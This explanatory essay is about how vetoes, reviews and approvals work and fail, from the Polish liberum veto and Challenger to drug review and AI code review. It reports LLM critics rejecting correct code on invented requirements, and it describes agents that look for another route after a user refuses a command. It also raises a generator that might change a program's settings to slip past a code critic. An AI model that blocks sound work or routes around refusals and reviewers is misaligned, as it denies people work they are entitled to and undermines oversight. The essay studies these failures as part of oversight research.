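In June 2026 the US government used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to remove two AI models from the market. On 12 June the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The administration said someone had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that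 could help cyberattackers. Anthropic replied that the test had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

The department eased the restrictions on 26 June and lifted them a few days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

The order depended on a broad reading of existing law. The department used a letter that can impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation usually needs. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule on military intelligence in certain countries but applied to foreigners of every nationality. The essay also casts doubt on whether answering a user's question exports a model, since the user never receives the model. In January the House had passed a bill to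 extend export law to this kind of remote access. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law had not traditionally covered such access.

Several commentators connect the order to the absence of a federal AI law. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, writes that without one the government can regulate AI companies only through "ad hoc legal contortions". The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, objects that the president took control of new model releases without explicit authority from Congress. It wants a law letting the government temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to disclosure and court review.

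But Congress had not rejected a licensing law that the administration wanted. Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order stating that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, also notes that any AI bill would have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. The lack of a law made an improvised use of export controls more likely, but the administration was not resorting to them after opponents had blocked a licensing law.

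The decisions then became even less public. Later in June OpenAI, another leading developer, limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration finished a "voluntary framework" for such releases in August but still had not published it in October. A researcher who counted AI laws or published regulations would find little sign that the government had been deciding when companies could release their models.

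### Counting decisions in every channel

Researchers can detect displacement by tracking a decision even after its original document is abandoned. Kaufman and Rogowski cite a study by Andrew Rudalevige of 237 executive orders that officials proposed between 1945 and 2001 but presidents never issued. About 18% of them, or about 43, later appeared as memoranda or in some other form, so anyone who looked only at executive orders would have wrongly counted them as stopped. Rudalevige (2016) also warns against calling every presidential directive an "executive order", as journalists often do. Rogowski would widen the count to include agency rules, because presidents choose the people who run the agencies.

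When nobody has kept a list of blocked proposals, one can compare totals before and after a new check. Suppose a city starts to require its council's approval for any contract above $1 million. In the next year, the number of such contracts falls from 50 to 20, while the number of smaller contracts rises from 200 to 290. Officials may have split 30 large contracts into three parts each rather than cut spending. Because the number of contracts can rise even if the city buys the same things, their total value is a better measure than the count.

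A common cause, such as a recession or a new mayor, can also reduce decisions in one channel and increase them in another. The case for displacement is stronger if the new decisions cover the same subjects as the blocked ones and follow soon after them, or if similar cities without the new rule had no such change. In an AI pipeline where a critic reviews changes to a program's code but not to its settings, the developer would need to log both kinds of change and check whether the generator changes the settings more often after the critic rejects its code.

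## Rules for overriding and escalating an objection

People have less reason to go around a veto if someone can overrule it through a recognised procedure. An **override** is a decision to proceed while an objection still stands, and **escalation** is referring the objection to someone else to decide. From the middle of the seventeenth century, the Sejm, the parliament of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, had no reliable way to do either.

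### The liberum veto

The Sejm worked by general consent, and before 1652 the great majority of its sessions ended in agreement. *Uwagi na marginesie książki Michała Zbigniewa Dankowskiego Liberum veto. Chluba czy przekleństwo?* (Lewandowska-Malec, 2025), a review of Michał Dankowski's book, describes how deputies reached agreement. They put off disputes to the next Sejm, looked for a compromise, or passed laws that bound only the regions whose deputies had accepted them. When some deputies threatened to walk out, the others mostly ignored them.

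In March 1652 a deputy named Władysław Siciński objected to prolonging the session and left. The presiding marshal suspended business and ordered a search for him, hoping he would withdraw the objection. After almost two days the marshal closed the session with no laws passed, according to Teologia Polityczna, a Polish journal. Lewandowska-Malec thinks the marshal was wrong to honour the objection of someone who had left, because nobody can negotiate with an absent deputy.

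By 1669 the Commonwealth's basic law included the liberum veto, a single deputy's right to stop the Sejm. It did more damage than an ordinary veto because the Sejm treated all the acts of a session as a whole, so an objection to one voided the rest. The king could not rule by decree, and the status quo continued until the next Sejm. About 150 Sejms met between 1573 and 1763, and 53 of them passed no laws, 32 because of the veto.

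Deputies tried to limit the veto by distinguishing objections that defended the law from those that served a private interest, and by refusing protests that arrived after a session had closed, but they failed. From 1666 the marshal had to suspend business whenever a deputy objected, and the suspension still counted toward the session's time limit.

Anyone who wanted the Sejm to fail had to win over only one deputy, whereas majority rule in a chamber of 170 would have required winning over 86. If each deputy had a 1% chance of accepting a bribe, there would be an 82% chance that at least one would accept. Twenty-eight sessions broke up between 1697 and 1763, and one history attributes 11 of the vetoes to Russia and seven each to Prussia and France. Zielińska, in *Jak liberum veto „wygórowało” w Rzeczypospolitej*, describes Russia as the veto's careful guardian, because a Sejm that passed nothing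 could not reform the country.

Much of the Sejm's work moved to regional assemblies, which local magnates usually dominated. Rye prices differed more between Polish cities while the Sejm was paralysed, perhaps because nobody was keeping tolls and measures uniform. The Poles eventually got around the veto by holding "confederated" Sejms, which could decide by majority, and one of these abolished the veto in 1791. By 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the whole country between them.

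Historians disagree about how much of this to blame on the rule. Władysław Konopczyński condemned it in 1918 as a constitutional anomaly, but later writers have judged it less harshly. Dankowski blames the nobles' short-sightedness more than the veto. Lewandowska-Malec replies that they had good reason to fear kings who wanted to arrange their own succession, and that wars and plague had already weakened the state. *Incredible commitment* (2025) blames a few powerful families, who had gained so much influence that they had less stake in the state's survival, and a king whose powers were too limited to settle their disputes. The record before 1652 shows that a norm of general consent need not paralyse a parliament, but once some deputies wanted the Sejm to fail, the others could not stop them.

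An individual veto can still be valuable. Li, Roland and Xie (2023) use a formal model in *Hobbesian Wars and Separation of Powers* to argue that, in a society with little cohesion, only an individual veto against persecution removes the risk of violent struggles over the government's power to persecute. The veto in their model covers only persecution, whereas the Polish veto also covered taxes, roads and the size of a bushel.

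### Overruling by a larger majority

Other institutions let an objection stop a proposal only under certain conditions.

| Rule and example | Who decides | On what evidence | By when | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermajority override (US presidential veto) | Two-thirds of those voting in each chamber | Anything they choose to consider | Before that Congress ends | The bill dies |
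| Delaying veto (British Parliament Acts) | A majority of the House of Commons | Anything, but the bill must be identical | The next session | The bill lapses |
| Appeal (US drug review) | A more senior official | The file the first reviewers saw | About 30 days | The refusal stands |
| Deadline (US drug review, 1938–62) | The original reviewer | The company's application | 60 days, or up to 180 if extended | The company may sell the drug |
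| Reasoned objection (internet standards) | The chair of a working group | Technical arguments | No fixed date | The draft does not advance |

Congress does not have to vote on a vetoed bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Veto Override Procedure in the House and Senate* (2026). If the chamber where the bill began fails to override the veto, the other chamber does not get to vote.

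By January 2026, presidents had vetoed 2,597 bills and Congress had overridden 112 of those vetoes, or 4%. But 1,066 were pocket vetoes, in which a president leaves a bill unsigned after Congress has adjourned, and Congress cannot override those. Congress overrode 7% of the other vetoes, and about 15% of those issued since 1961. These rates don't show how often the president was right, because presidents can avoid vetoes they expect to lose.

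In December 2025 President Trump vetoed two bills, one on a water pipeline in Colorado and one on land for the Miccosukee Tribe in Florida. Both had passed the House and Senate unanimously, according to CBS News' *House fails to override Trump's vetoes of 2 bills that passed unanimously*. The House failed to override either veto. Axios' *House Republicans vote to sustain Trump vetoes* (2026) reports votes of 248 to 177 and 236 to 188, both well short of the required two-thirds, and treats them as a sign of Trump's influence over his party.

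The bills had not changed, though Trump had given reasons, including the pipeline's cost, and some members may not have looked closely at the bills the first time, when nobody opposed them. A supermajority vote shows how many people are willing to oppose whoever objected, which may have little to do with whether the objection is sound. A president can prevent an override of any veto by putting enough pressure on just over a third of one chamber.

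When a group decides several issues at once by simple majority, it may replace one policy with a second, the second with a third, and the third with the first. Requiring unanimity prevents such cycles but lets anyone block a change. In *On 64%-Majority Rule* (1988), the economists Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff showed that, under certain conditions, a 64% majority is enough to prevent the cycles.

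Suppose each voter has an ideal point, as in Tsebelis's model, and prefers whichever policy is nearer. In a vote between two policies, a straight line halfway between them divides the voters into two camps. If the voters are spread evenly over a triangle, the camp that does not include the average position can contain at most five-ninths of them, or about 56%. This maximum rises with more issues but never exceeds 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63.2%. If a change requires 64% of the vote, the new policy must therefore be closer to the average position than the one it replaces, so the group can never return to a policy it has left, and nothing can defeat a policy at the average.

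The result requires a large number of voters whose views are spread around a single broad peak, with no separate clusters. If they form three equal camps at the corners of a triangle, any two camps have 67% of the votes and can always agree on a change, so cycles are possible again. The theorem therefore fits a polarised legislature poorly. It also does not show that a policy with 64% support is a good one, because it concerns people's preferences, not whether they have judged the facts correctly.

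### Vetoes that only delay

The House of Lords blocked the British government's budget in 1909. The Parliament Act 1911 then replaced the Lords' veto over most bills with a power to delay them for up to two sessions, and a second Act in 1949 cut the delay to about a year. According to the Institute for Government, the reasoning behind the Acts is that the Lords may ask the Commons to think again, but the elected chamber should eventually get its way.

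The Hansard Society explains that the Commons must pass the bill again in identical form. This keeps a government from using the override to pass a bill the Lords have never seen, but it also discourages the government from improving the bill in the meantime.

Governments have seldom needed the procedure. UK Parliament's *Legislation affecting the House of Lords* lists four Acts passed this way since 1949, including the 2004 ban on hunting with dogs, and there were three before that. Governments reintroduced three other bills with the override in mind, and the Lords eventually agreed to them.

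A delaying veto works best when a proposal will be worth almost as much a year later. If an election is near, the Lords can still kill a bill by delaying it. The government can also misuse its power to override them. In 1948 the Lords twice rejected a bill to shorten their power of delay, and the government used the Parliament Act 1911 to pass it without their consent. But the Parliament Acts exclude any bill to prolong a parliament beyond five years, so the Lords keep a full veto over a change that would let the Commons majority postpone an election.

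### Objections that must give a reason

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, looks for "rough consensus" and avoids deciding by vote. Anyone can join its working groups, so a company could win a vote by signing up its staff. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Pete Resnick, 2014) explains how rough consensus works. An objector has to give a technical reason, and the group has to consider and answer it but does not have to satisfy the objector. The chair then judges whether any serious objection remains unanswered.

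By this standard, a proposal with 100 supporters may still fail if five people have found a fault that nobody can explain away. It may pass with five supporters and 100 opponents if the opponents have only repeated an objection that the group has already answered. Participants sometimes hum for or against an idea to help the chair find out whether there are objections to discuss. Anyone who thinks the chair has misjudged the consensus can appeal to more senior bodies.

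Rough consensus suits questions with technical answers. It would protect a landowner poorly, because "I would lose my field" is not a flaw in the design of a road. It also depends on the chair, who may have a stake in the outcome and declare an objection answered too soon. A determined objector can keep thinking of new reasons, and other people have to spend time answering each one. A language model can write plausible reasons with very little compute, so an AI pipeline would do better to require something it can check, such as a test that the proposed code fails.

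### How strong an objection has to be

Whoever rules on an objection still has to decide how convincing it must be. Let *A* be the loss from wrongly accepting a bad proposal and *R* the loss from wrongly rejecting a good one. Let *q* be the probability that the proposal is bad, given everything known about it, including the objection. Going ahead has an expected loss of *qA*, and upholding the objection has an expected loss of (1 − *q*)*R*. Upholding it is better when *qA* is larger than (1 − *q*)*R*, which means when

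*q* > *R* / (*A* + *R*).

If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50%. If *A* is nine times *R*, the threshold is 10%, so an objection should sometimes succeed even when the proposal is probably good.

In the earlier example of 80 good and 20 bad proposals, one reviewer's objection raises the chance that a proposal is bad from 20% to 64%. If a second, independent reviewer approves it, the chance falls to 37%. That is low enough to justify overruling the objection when the two losses are equal, but not when *A* is nine times *R*. In that case, it would take three independent approvals to outweigh the objection, which would bring the chance down to 6%.

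The threshold also depends on whether people can undo the decision. Suppose *A* is 9 and *R* is 1, but someone would notice a bad change and reverse it after it had done a tenth of the harm. *A* then falls to 0.9 and the threshold rises from 10% to 53%. If the sponsor can resubmit a good proposal next month, *R* is only the harm from a month's delay, and a weaker objection is enough to block it.

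A third option is to wait for more information. With *A* at 9, *R* at 1 and a 20% chance that the proposal is bad, going ahead has an expected loss of 1.8 and refusing has one of 0.8. A test that would settle the question is therefore worth running if the losses from the test and the delay total less than 0.8. If the chance is only 1%, that limit falls to 0.09. Waiting is most valuable when the probability is near the threshold, and it is pointless if no result could change the decision. It is also more valuable when approval is irreversible, because nobody can act on what they learn afterwards.

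Either side can manipulate this rule by exaggerating its estimates of loss. An objector can push the threshold close to zero by calling every possible harm a catastrophe, and a sponsor can raise it by calling every delay ruinous. Organisations can limit this by agreeing on loss estimates for each type of decision before considering a particular proposal.

### The *Challenger* launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. They feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints and let hot gas escape. They recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature of any previous launch, and the forecast was far colder than that.

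NASA managers challenged the recommendation against launching Challenger, and Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion. There, one Thiokol manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then approved the launch without the engineers' agreement. A booster joint failed, and all seven astronauts died.

The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the officials who made the final decision to launch did not know about the engineers' initial advice. The objection had gone no higher than the managers who overruled it. Some of the engineers also felt that they had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove that it was safe.

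Requiring proof of danger before postponing a launch sets the threshold close to 100%, although losing a shuttle and its crew is vastly worse than a postponement. The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley (1989) later used data from earlier flights to estimate the chance of a catastrophic joint failure as at least 13% at 31°F and about 2% at 60°F. A short delay until a warmer day would therefore have cut the risk by about 11 percentage points.

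The night before the Challenger launch, the engineers discussed only flights on which the O-rings had been damaged, and these showed no clear link with temperature. The commission later included flights without damage and found that every launch below 61°F had damaged an O-ring, compared with four of the 21 at higher temperatures. A rule that counted only reasoned objections would not have saved the crew unless the engineers had also been given time to make this comparison.

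NASA strengthened its procedures after losing a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003. It gave engineering and safety officials a line of authority separate from that of the project managers, and it set up a formal dissent process. Someone who disagrees with a decision can choose to support it anyway or ask for a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. The dispute goes to the next level of management and, if necessary, up to NASA's head, the Administrator. A project manager may go ahead at risk in the meantime, but must tell the next level.

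In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer opposed launching the shuttle *Discovery* because foam might break off the fuel tank and damage the shuttle. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them. They recorded their objections but did not try to stop the launch, because the crew could have sheltered on the International Space Station if the shuttle had been damaged. NASA could still have lost the shuttle. *Discovery* returned safely, but a single safe flight is weak evidence that Griffin was right. The decision process was more clearly an improvement on the 1986 *Challenger* launch, because Griffin knew about the objections when he accepted the risk.

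Managers can still undermine the process by letting staff know that a formal dissent will hurt their careers, or by arguing over the wording of the joint document until after the launch. Staff can abuse it by escalating every minor disagreement.

### Appeals and deadlines in drug review

When the FDA refuses to approve a drug, the company can appeal to the officials above the division that reviewed it, one level at a time. The appeal must be based on the evidence the division saw, so a company with new data must submit it to the division first. This prevents companies from saving evidence for a more sympathetic official. But each level still gives the company another chance of approval. Retries in an AI pipeline also add chances of approval, which is a reason to limit them.

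Senior officials can overrule their reviewers without an appeal from the company. In 2016 Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, decided to approve eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease. The agency's reviewers thought the evidence, mainly from a study of 12 boys, was too weak. Ellis Unger, a senior official who agreed with them, appealed through the FDA's internal process for scientific disputes. The commissioner, Robert Califf, left the decision to Woodcock. The approval was conditional on a further trial, which made it partly reversible.

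Peter Marks, another FDA centre director, overruled reviewers in 2023 and 2024 to approve Elevidys, a gene therapy for the same disease, and then to widen its use. In 2025 two teenagers who could no longer walk died of liver failure after receiving it, and the FDA later restricted it to patients who can walk. The deaths support the reviewers' caution, but two cases are too few to show whether the overrides did more harm than good. For a fatal disease without good treatments, *R* is large too. Frequent overrides may also discourage reviewers from objecting at all.

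The effect of a deadline depends on what happens when it passes. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA had not objected within 60 days, or 180 if the agency extended the period. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, repeatedly found the application incomplete, and the clock restarted each time the company resubmitted it. While the application was still pending, doctors abroad discovered that thalidomide caused severe birth defects. Restarting the clock protected the public, but a reviewer could have blocked a good drug indefinitely in the same way. Congress ended automatic approval in 1962.

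Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help the FDA hire reviewers, and the agency has promised to act on most applications by a set date. The usual target is now ten months, or six for priority drugs. A drug stays unapproved if the FDA misses the date, but the agency has to account for its delays.

Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that approvals bunched up just before the deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff disputed some of the data. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues again linked approvals just before the deadline with more safety problems.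 The comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, so any tendency for difficult applications to take longer to review would not explain why the problems were concentrated before it.

Reviewers and companies can both game the current deadlines. A refusal counts as meeting the target, so a reviewer who is short of time can send an application back with a list of questions. A company that expects a refusal can submit a large amount of new data late in the review, which may extend it by three months.

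## How review becomes a rubber stamp

Rules for overriding an objection work only if somebody weighs the objection first. People may stop weighing objections when most of the ones they get are false. Reviewers may also stop objecting because they expect to lose. In both cases the review formally continues but no longer affects what passes.

### When most objections are false

Suppose 1,000 proposals arrive and 2% of them are bad. A reviewer flags 90% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones, which makes 18 correct flags and 196 false ones. Only 8.4% of the flags are right, although the reviewer judges most proposals correctly. Good proposals outnumber bad ones by 49 to 1, so even a modest error rate on good proposals produces far more false flags than correct ones.

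| Share of proposals that are bad | Bad proposals flagged | Good proposals flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 20% | 8.4% |
| 2% | 100% | 20% | 9.3% |
| 2% | 90% | 5% | 27% |
| 2% | 90% | 1% | 65% |
| 20% | 90% | 20% | 53% |

Raising fewer false alarms would make the reviewer's flags much more accurate, while catching every bad proposal would barely help. The last row shows that the same reviewer's flags are much more likely to be correct when bad proposals are common. A developer who tests an AI critic on a set in which half the proposals are bad would find 82% of its flags correct, but that share could be much lower in use if bad proposals are rarer there.

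If it takes five minutes to check a flag properly, 214 flags take almost 18 hours, or about an hour for each bad proposal found. A reviewer who dismisses them all unread will be right 11 times out of 12. Dismissing every flag is also better than upholding every flag, unless a bad proposal does at least 11 times as much harm as a good one does good. But a flagged proposal is still about 33 times as likely to be bad as an unflagged one, and a reviewer who has stopped reading the flags loses that information.

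### Medication alerts in hospitals

Hospital software checks prescriptions and warns the doctor about allergies, wrong doses and drugs that interact badly, but the doctor can usually override the warning. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and estimated that doctors override 79.8% of alerts about drug interactions. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that the software at two Saudi hospitals produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients, and that staff overrode 95% of all alerts.

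Many of these overrides are correct. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which experts judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined the 62 primary care providers who overrode interaction alerts most often, at practices that had already screened out many unimportant warnings. Even in this group, 68.2% of the sampled overrides were appropriate. The others exposed patients to dangers such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. Five of the 23 studies in the 2020 review looked for harm, and all five found more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides.

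The usual explanation is **alert fatigue**. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms turn overriding into a habit, and doctors then miss the true alarms. Yet few researchers have measured alert fatigue. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found that only one of 22 systematic reviews defined it in a testable way. They suggest comparing types of alert. Doctors who have stopped reading alerts should override every type at a similar rate, while doctors who misjudge one kind of risk will make most of their mistakes on alerts about that risk.

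One outpatient study in Poly and colleagues' review shows some of each pattern. Doctors overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about kidney function, but experts judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney ones. The nearly equal override rates suggest fatigue. But the same doctors overrode only 29% of warnings about duplicate drugs, so they were not dismissing everything. The remedy depends on the cause. Ray and colleagues point out that making alerts more specific helps if doctors are tired of false alarms. If doctors underestimate a particular danger, explaining its severity more clearly may help more, and cutting alerts could remove warnings they need.

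### Approving an AI agent's commands

AI coding agents often ask users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes **approval fatigue**, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone is weak evidence of approval fatigue, because most of the commands are probably safe.

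Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, changing only the displayed text so that nothing harmful could run. Testers refused 13.6% of these commands. They refused about 17% of those shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

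The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic was also justifying its decision to make the automated check the default. Its comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it does not show how many safe ones the check would block. These limitations do less to explain the decline over a session, which is what one would expect if approval had become a habit.

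The wording of a request matters as well as the number of requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, whereas *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most approval requests in commercial products show only a one-line command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the user had approved a request that did not make its effects clear. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine but permits whatever code the script contains.

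Running the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits the damage it can do, can reduce the number of requests because the agent asks only about actions that reach outside. Anthropic reports that this cut requests by 84%. If all the removed requests were harmless, the dangerous share of the rest would be about six times as high, so each would be more worth reading.

### Reviewers who expect to be overruled

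Objecting takes time and sometimes loses the reviewer goodwill. Suppose a reviewer values stopping a bad proposal at 10 and avoiding the trouble of objecting at 1. If the reviewer is certain the proposal is bad, objecting is worthwhile as long as it has more than a 10% chance of succeeding. If the reviewer is only 40% sure, the chance has to be above 25%. As overrides become more common, reviewers will therefore first drop the objections they are least sure about, although a second opinion would be most useful in those cases.

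False alarms can start to turn review into a rubber stamp. A manager who has dismissed many false objections may begin to dismiss valid ones too, and the reviewer then has less reason to raise them. The number of overrides will eventually fall, which may look like better cooperation.

The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for fatigue, partly because unspoken objections leave no record. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a closely related study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. It also notes that developers design agents to look for another route after a refusal. A user who objects to what the agent is trying to do may find that refusing one command does not stop it, and reasonably conclude that refusing is a waste of time.

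### When the work outgrows the reviewers

Review can also become superficial because there is too much to read. In June 2025 a software company set out to use AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers went from proposing an average of 21 changes a month to 44. The company's total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

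| Share of proposed changes that received | Before the target | At the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These percentages understate the shift, because the total was growing. Developers now proposed about 310 changes for every 100 they had proposed before. The number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

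The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. Perhaps much of the earlier human review had been unnecessary, or the automated reviewers replaced it adequately. He and colleagues take the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but warn that reversals miss many defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. People may also be slower to notice a fault in code that nobody has read closely. An approval without a comment doesn't prove carelessness, since the reviewer may have read the change and had nothing to add. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as written by AI received about 9% more human comments than the others, so reviewers were not simply approving AI's work without scrutiny.

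Open-source projects show a similar decline in comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code for AI research and development and found that people continued to review about 80% of the changes made without traceable use of AI. But by June 2026, comments per thousand lines on those changes had fallen to 46% of their early 2024 level, and on AI-assisted changes to 36%. A project that tracked only whether reviews took place would have missed this decline. Some of it may reflect longer code that needs less comment per line.

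### A court that almost never refuses

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether federal agencies may carry out surveillance for intelligence purposes, and it normally hears only the government's side. Between 1979 and 2012 it denied 11 of 33,900 requests, and critics called it a rubber stamp. In *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, Clarke replies that the approval rate is poor evidence for this. Applications take time and a refusal is embarrassing, so government lawyers who have learned the court's standard will not submit requests they expect to lose. Ordinary American courts approved wiretap requests at a similar rate, 99.93% between 1968 and 2012.

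The court also tells the government its view before the final application. Walton (2013), then its presiding judge, explained the procedure to senators. The government submits a draft, usually at least a week ahead. A staff lawyer looks for weaknesses and often telephones with questions, and the judge then indicates a likely decision. The government can add information, narrow the request or drop it. Over three months in 2013, the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters, though Walton admitted that which changes counted could be a matter of judgement.

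The choice of denominator makes a large difference here, as it did for failed bills in Congress. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reports that in 2025 the court approved electronic surveillance in all 250 final applications that requested it. The courts' administrative office counts drafts, including requests for physical searches. The court changed or refused 39% of the 257 drafts, modifying 82, denying 15 in part and denying three completely. It granted the other 157 as proposed.

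Clarke's argument does not show that the court's review is good. If the court were lax, government lawyers would learn that too, and the court would still approve nearly everything they submitted. Better evidence comes from an audit by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General (2021), the Justice Department's watchdog, which examined 29 applications that the court had approved in fiscal years 2015 to 2019. The department's own check of those applications found 209 errors, four of which it considered material. The court had no opposing lawyer to point them out, so its judges may test the government's legal case seriously and still miss false statements of fact.

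### Tests for empty approval

An approval rate, whether from a court or from an AI manager that grants most requests, has to be compared with the quality of what the reviewer sees. The most direct check is to plant errors, as Anthropic did, and count how many the reviewer catches. The test should also include sound proposals, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error. The planted proposals need to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot the test. Even a test with 20 errors can expose a bad reviewer. Someone who catches 14% of errors has only about a 5% chance of missing 20 in a row, so a reviewer who misses all 20 probably catches less than 14%.

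Planted errors test only whether reviewers catch the faults somebody thought to plant. Tracking what happens after an override can reveal others. In the earlier example, if people override every flag unread, 8.4% of the proposals they let through will be bad. If they read the flags, dismiss all the false ones and uphold nine in ten of the true ones, the figure will be about 0.9%. This test can be slow, because some harm appears late, and it misses harm that never comes to light. Only five of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review assessed clinical outcomes.

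Time is easier to measure, but it can only show that a review was inadequate. Someone who approves a 600-line change in ten seconds has not read it, but someone who takes an hour may have studied it closely or spent most of that time on something else. If an organisation sets a minimum time, reviewers can leave the page open until it has passed.

Another test of review is whether reviewers approve good proposals more often than bad ones. Anthropic's testers approved about 95% of the dangerous commands that came late in a session, while ordinary users approve 97% of all requests. These were different people in different settings, but the gap is so small that a late approval is almost no evidence that a command is safe. The kidney and allergy alerts failed a similar test.

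Ray and colleagues recommend defining alert fatigue as a significant and lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. To use this measure, an organisation has to start testing its reviewers while they are still fresh. If it waits until it suspects a problem, it may mistake a tired reviewer's performance for the normal standard.

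## Language-model critics that reject correct work

A language-model critic that rejects much of the correct code it reviews can cause alert fatigue in developers. A generator that revises its answers in response to such a critic may also make a correct answer wrong.

### Five models review 1,400 programs

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) measured how often language-model critics reject correct code. They paired a correct program with a buggy one for each of more than 700 short programming tasks from three public collections (HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs). Five models checked each program against a written description of what it should do, without running it.

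The models reviewed every program under three prompts. The shortest asked only for a yes or no, and a longer one also asked for an explanation. The longest asked for a yes or no and, if the answer was no, an explanation and corrected code. The table compares the shortest and longest prompts on HumanEval.

| Model | False rejections: verdict only | False rejections: verdict, explanation and fix | False acceptances: verdict only | False acceptances: verdict, explanation and fix |
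|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |

On MBPP, GPT-4o's false rejection rate rose from 35.9% to 87.9%, while its false acceptance rate fell from 3.7% to almost zero. Most of the increase in false rejections came from asking for an explanation, which alone raised the rate to 74.1%. Mistral's model, however, made fewer false rejections when it had to explain its verdict but not write a fix.

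On HumanEval, the longest prompt made GPT-4o reject 77 more correct programs and four more buggy ones. With equal numbers of correct and buggy programs, using this prompt is worthwhile only if a buggy program does more than 19 times as much harm as a correct one does good. With four correct programs for every buggy one, the harm would have to be more than 77 times the good.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 false rejections by the model's stated reason. In 48.2% of them the reason was an alleged error in the program's logic, often with no example of an input on which the program would fail. Another 14.1% were based on an invented requirement, 13.2% on a supposed mistake at a boundary (such as stopping a loop one step early), and 11.7% on a misreading of the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare. GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict in 61 reviews, and 93% of these were rejections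 of programs that the explanation supported.

As a remedy, Jin and Chen test the critic's fix. When a critic rejects a program and supplies a corrected version, their filter runs both versions on the collection's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o.

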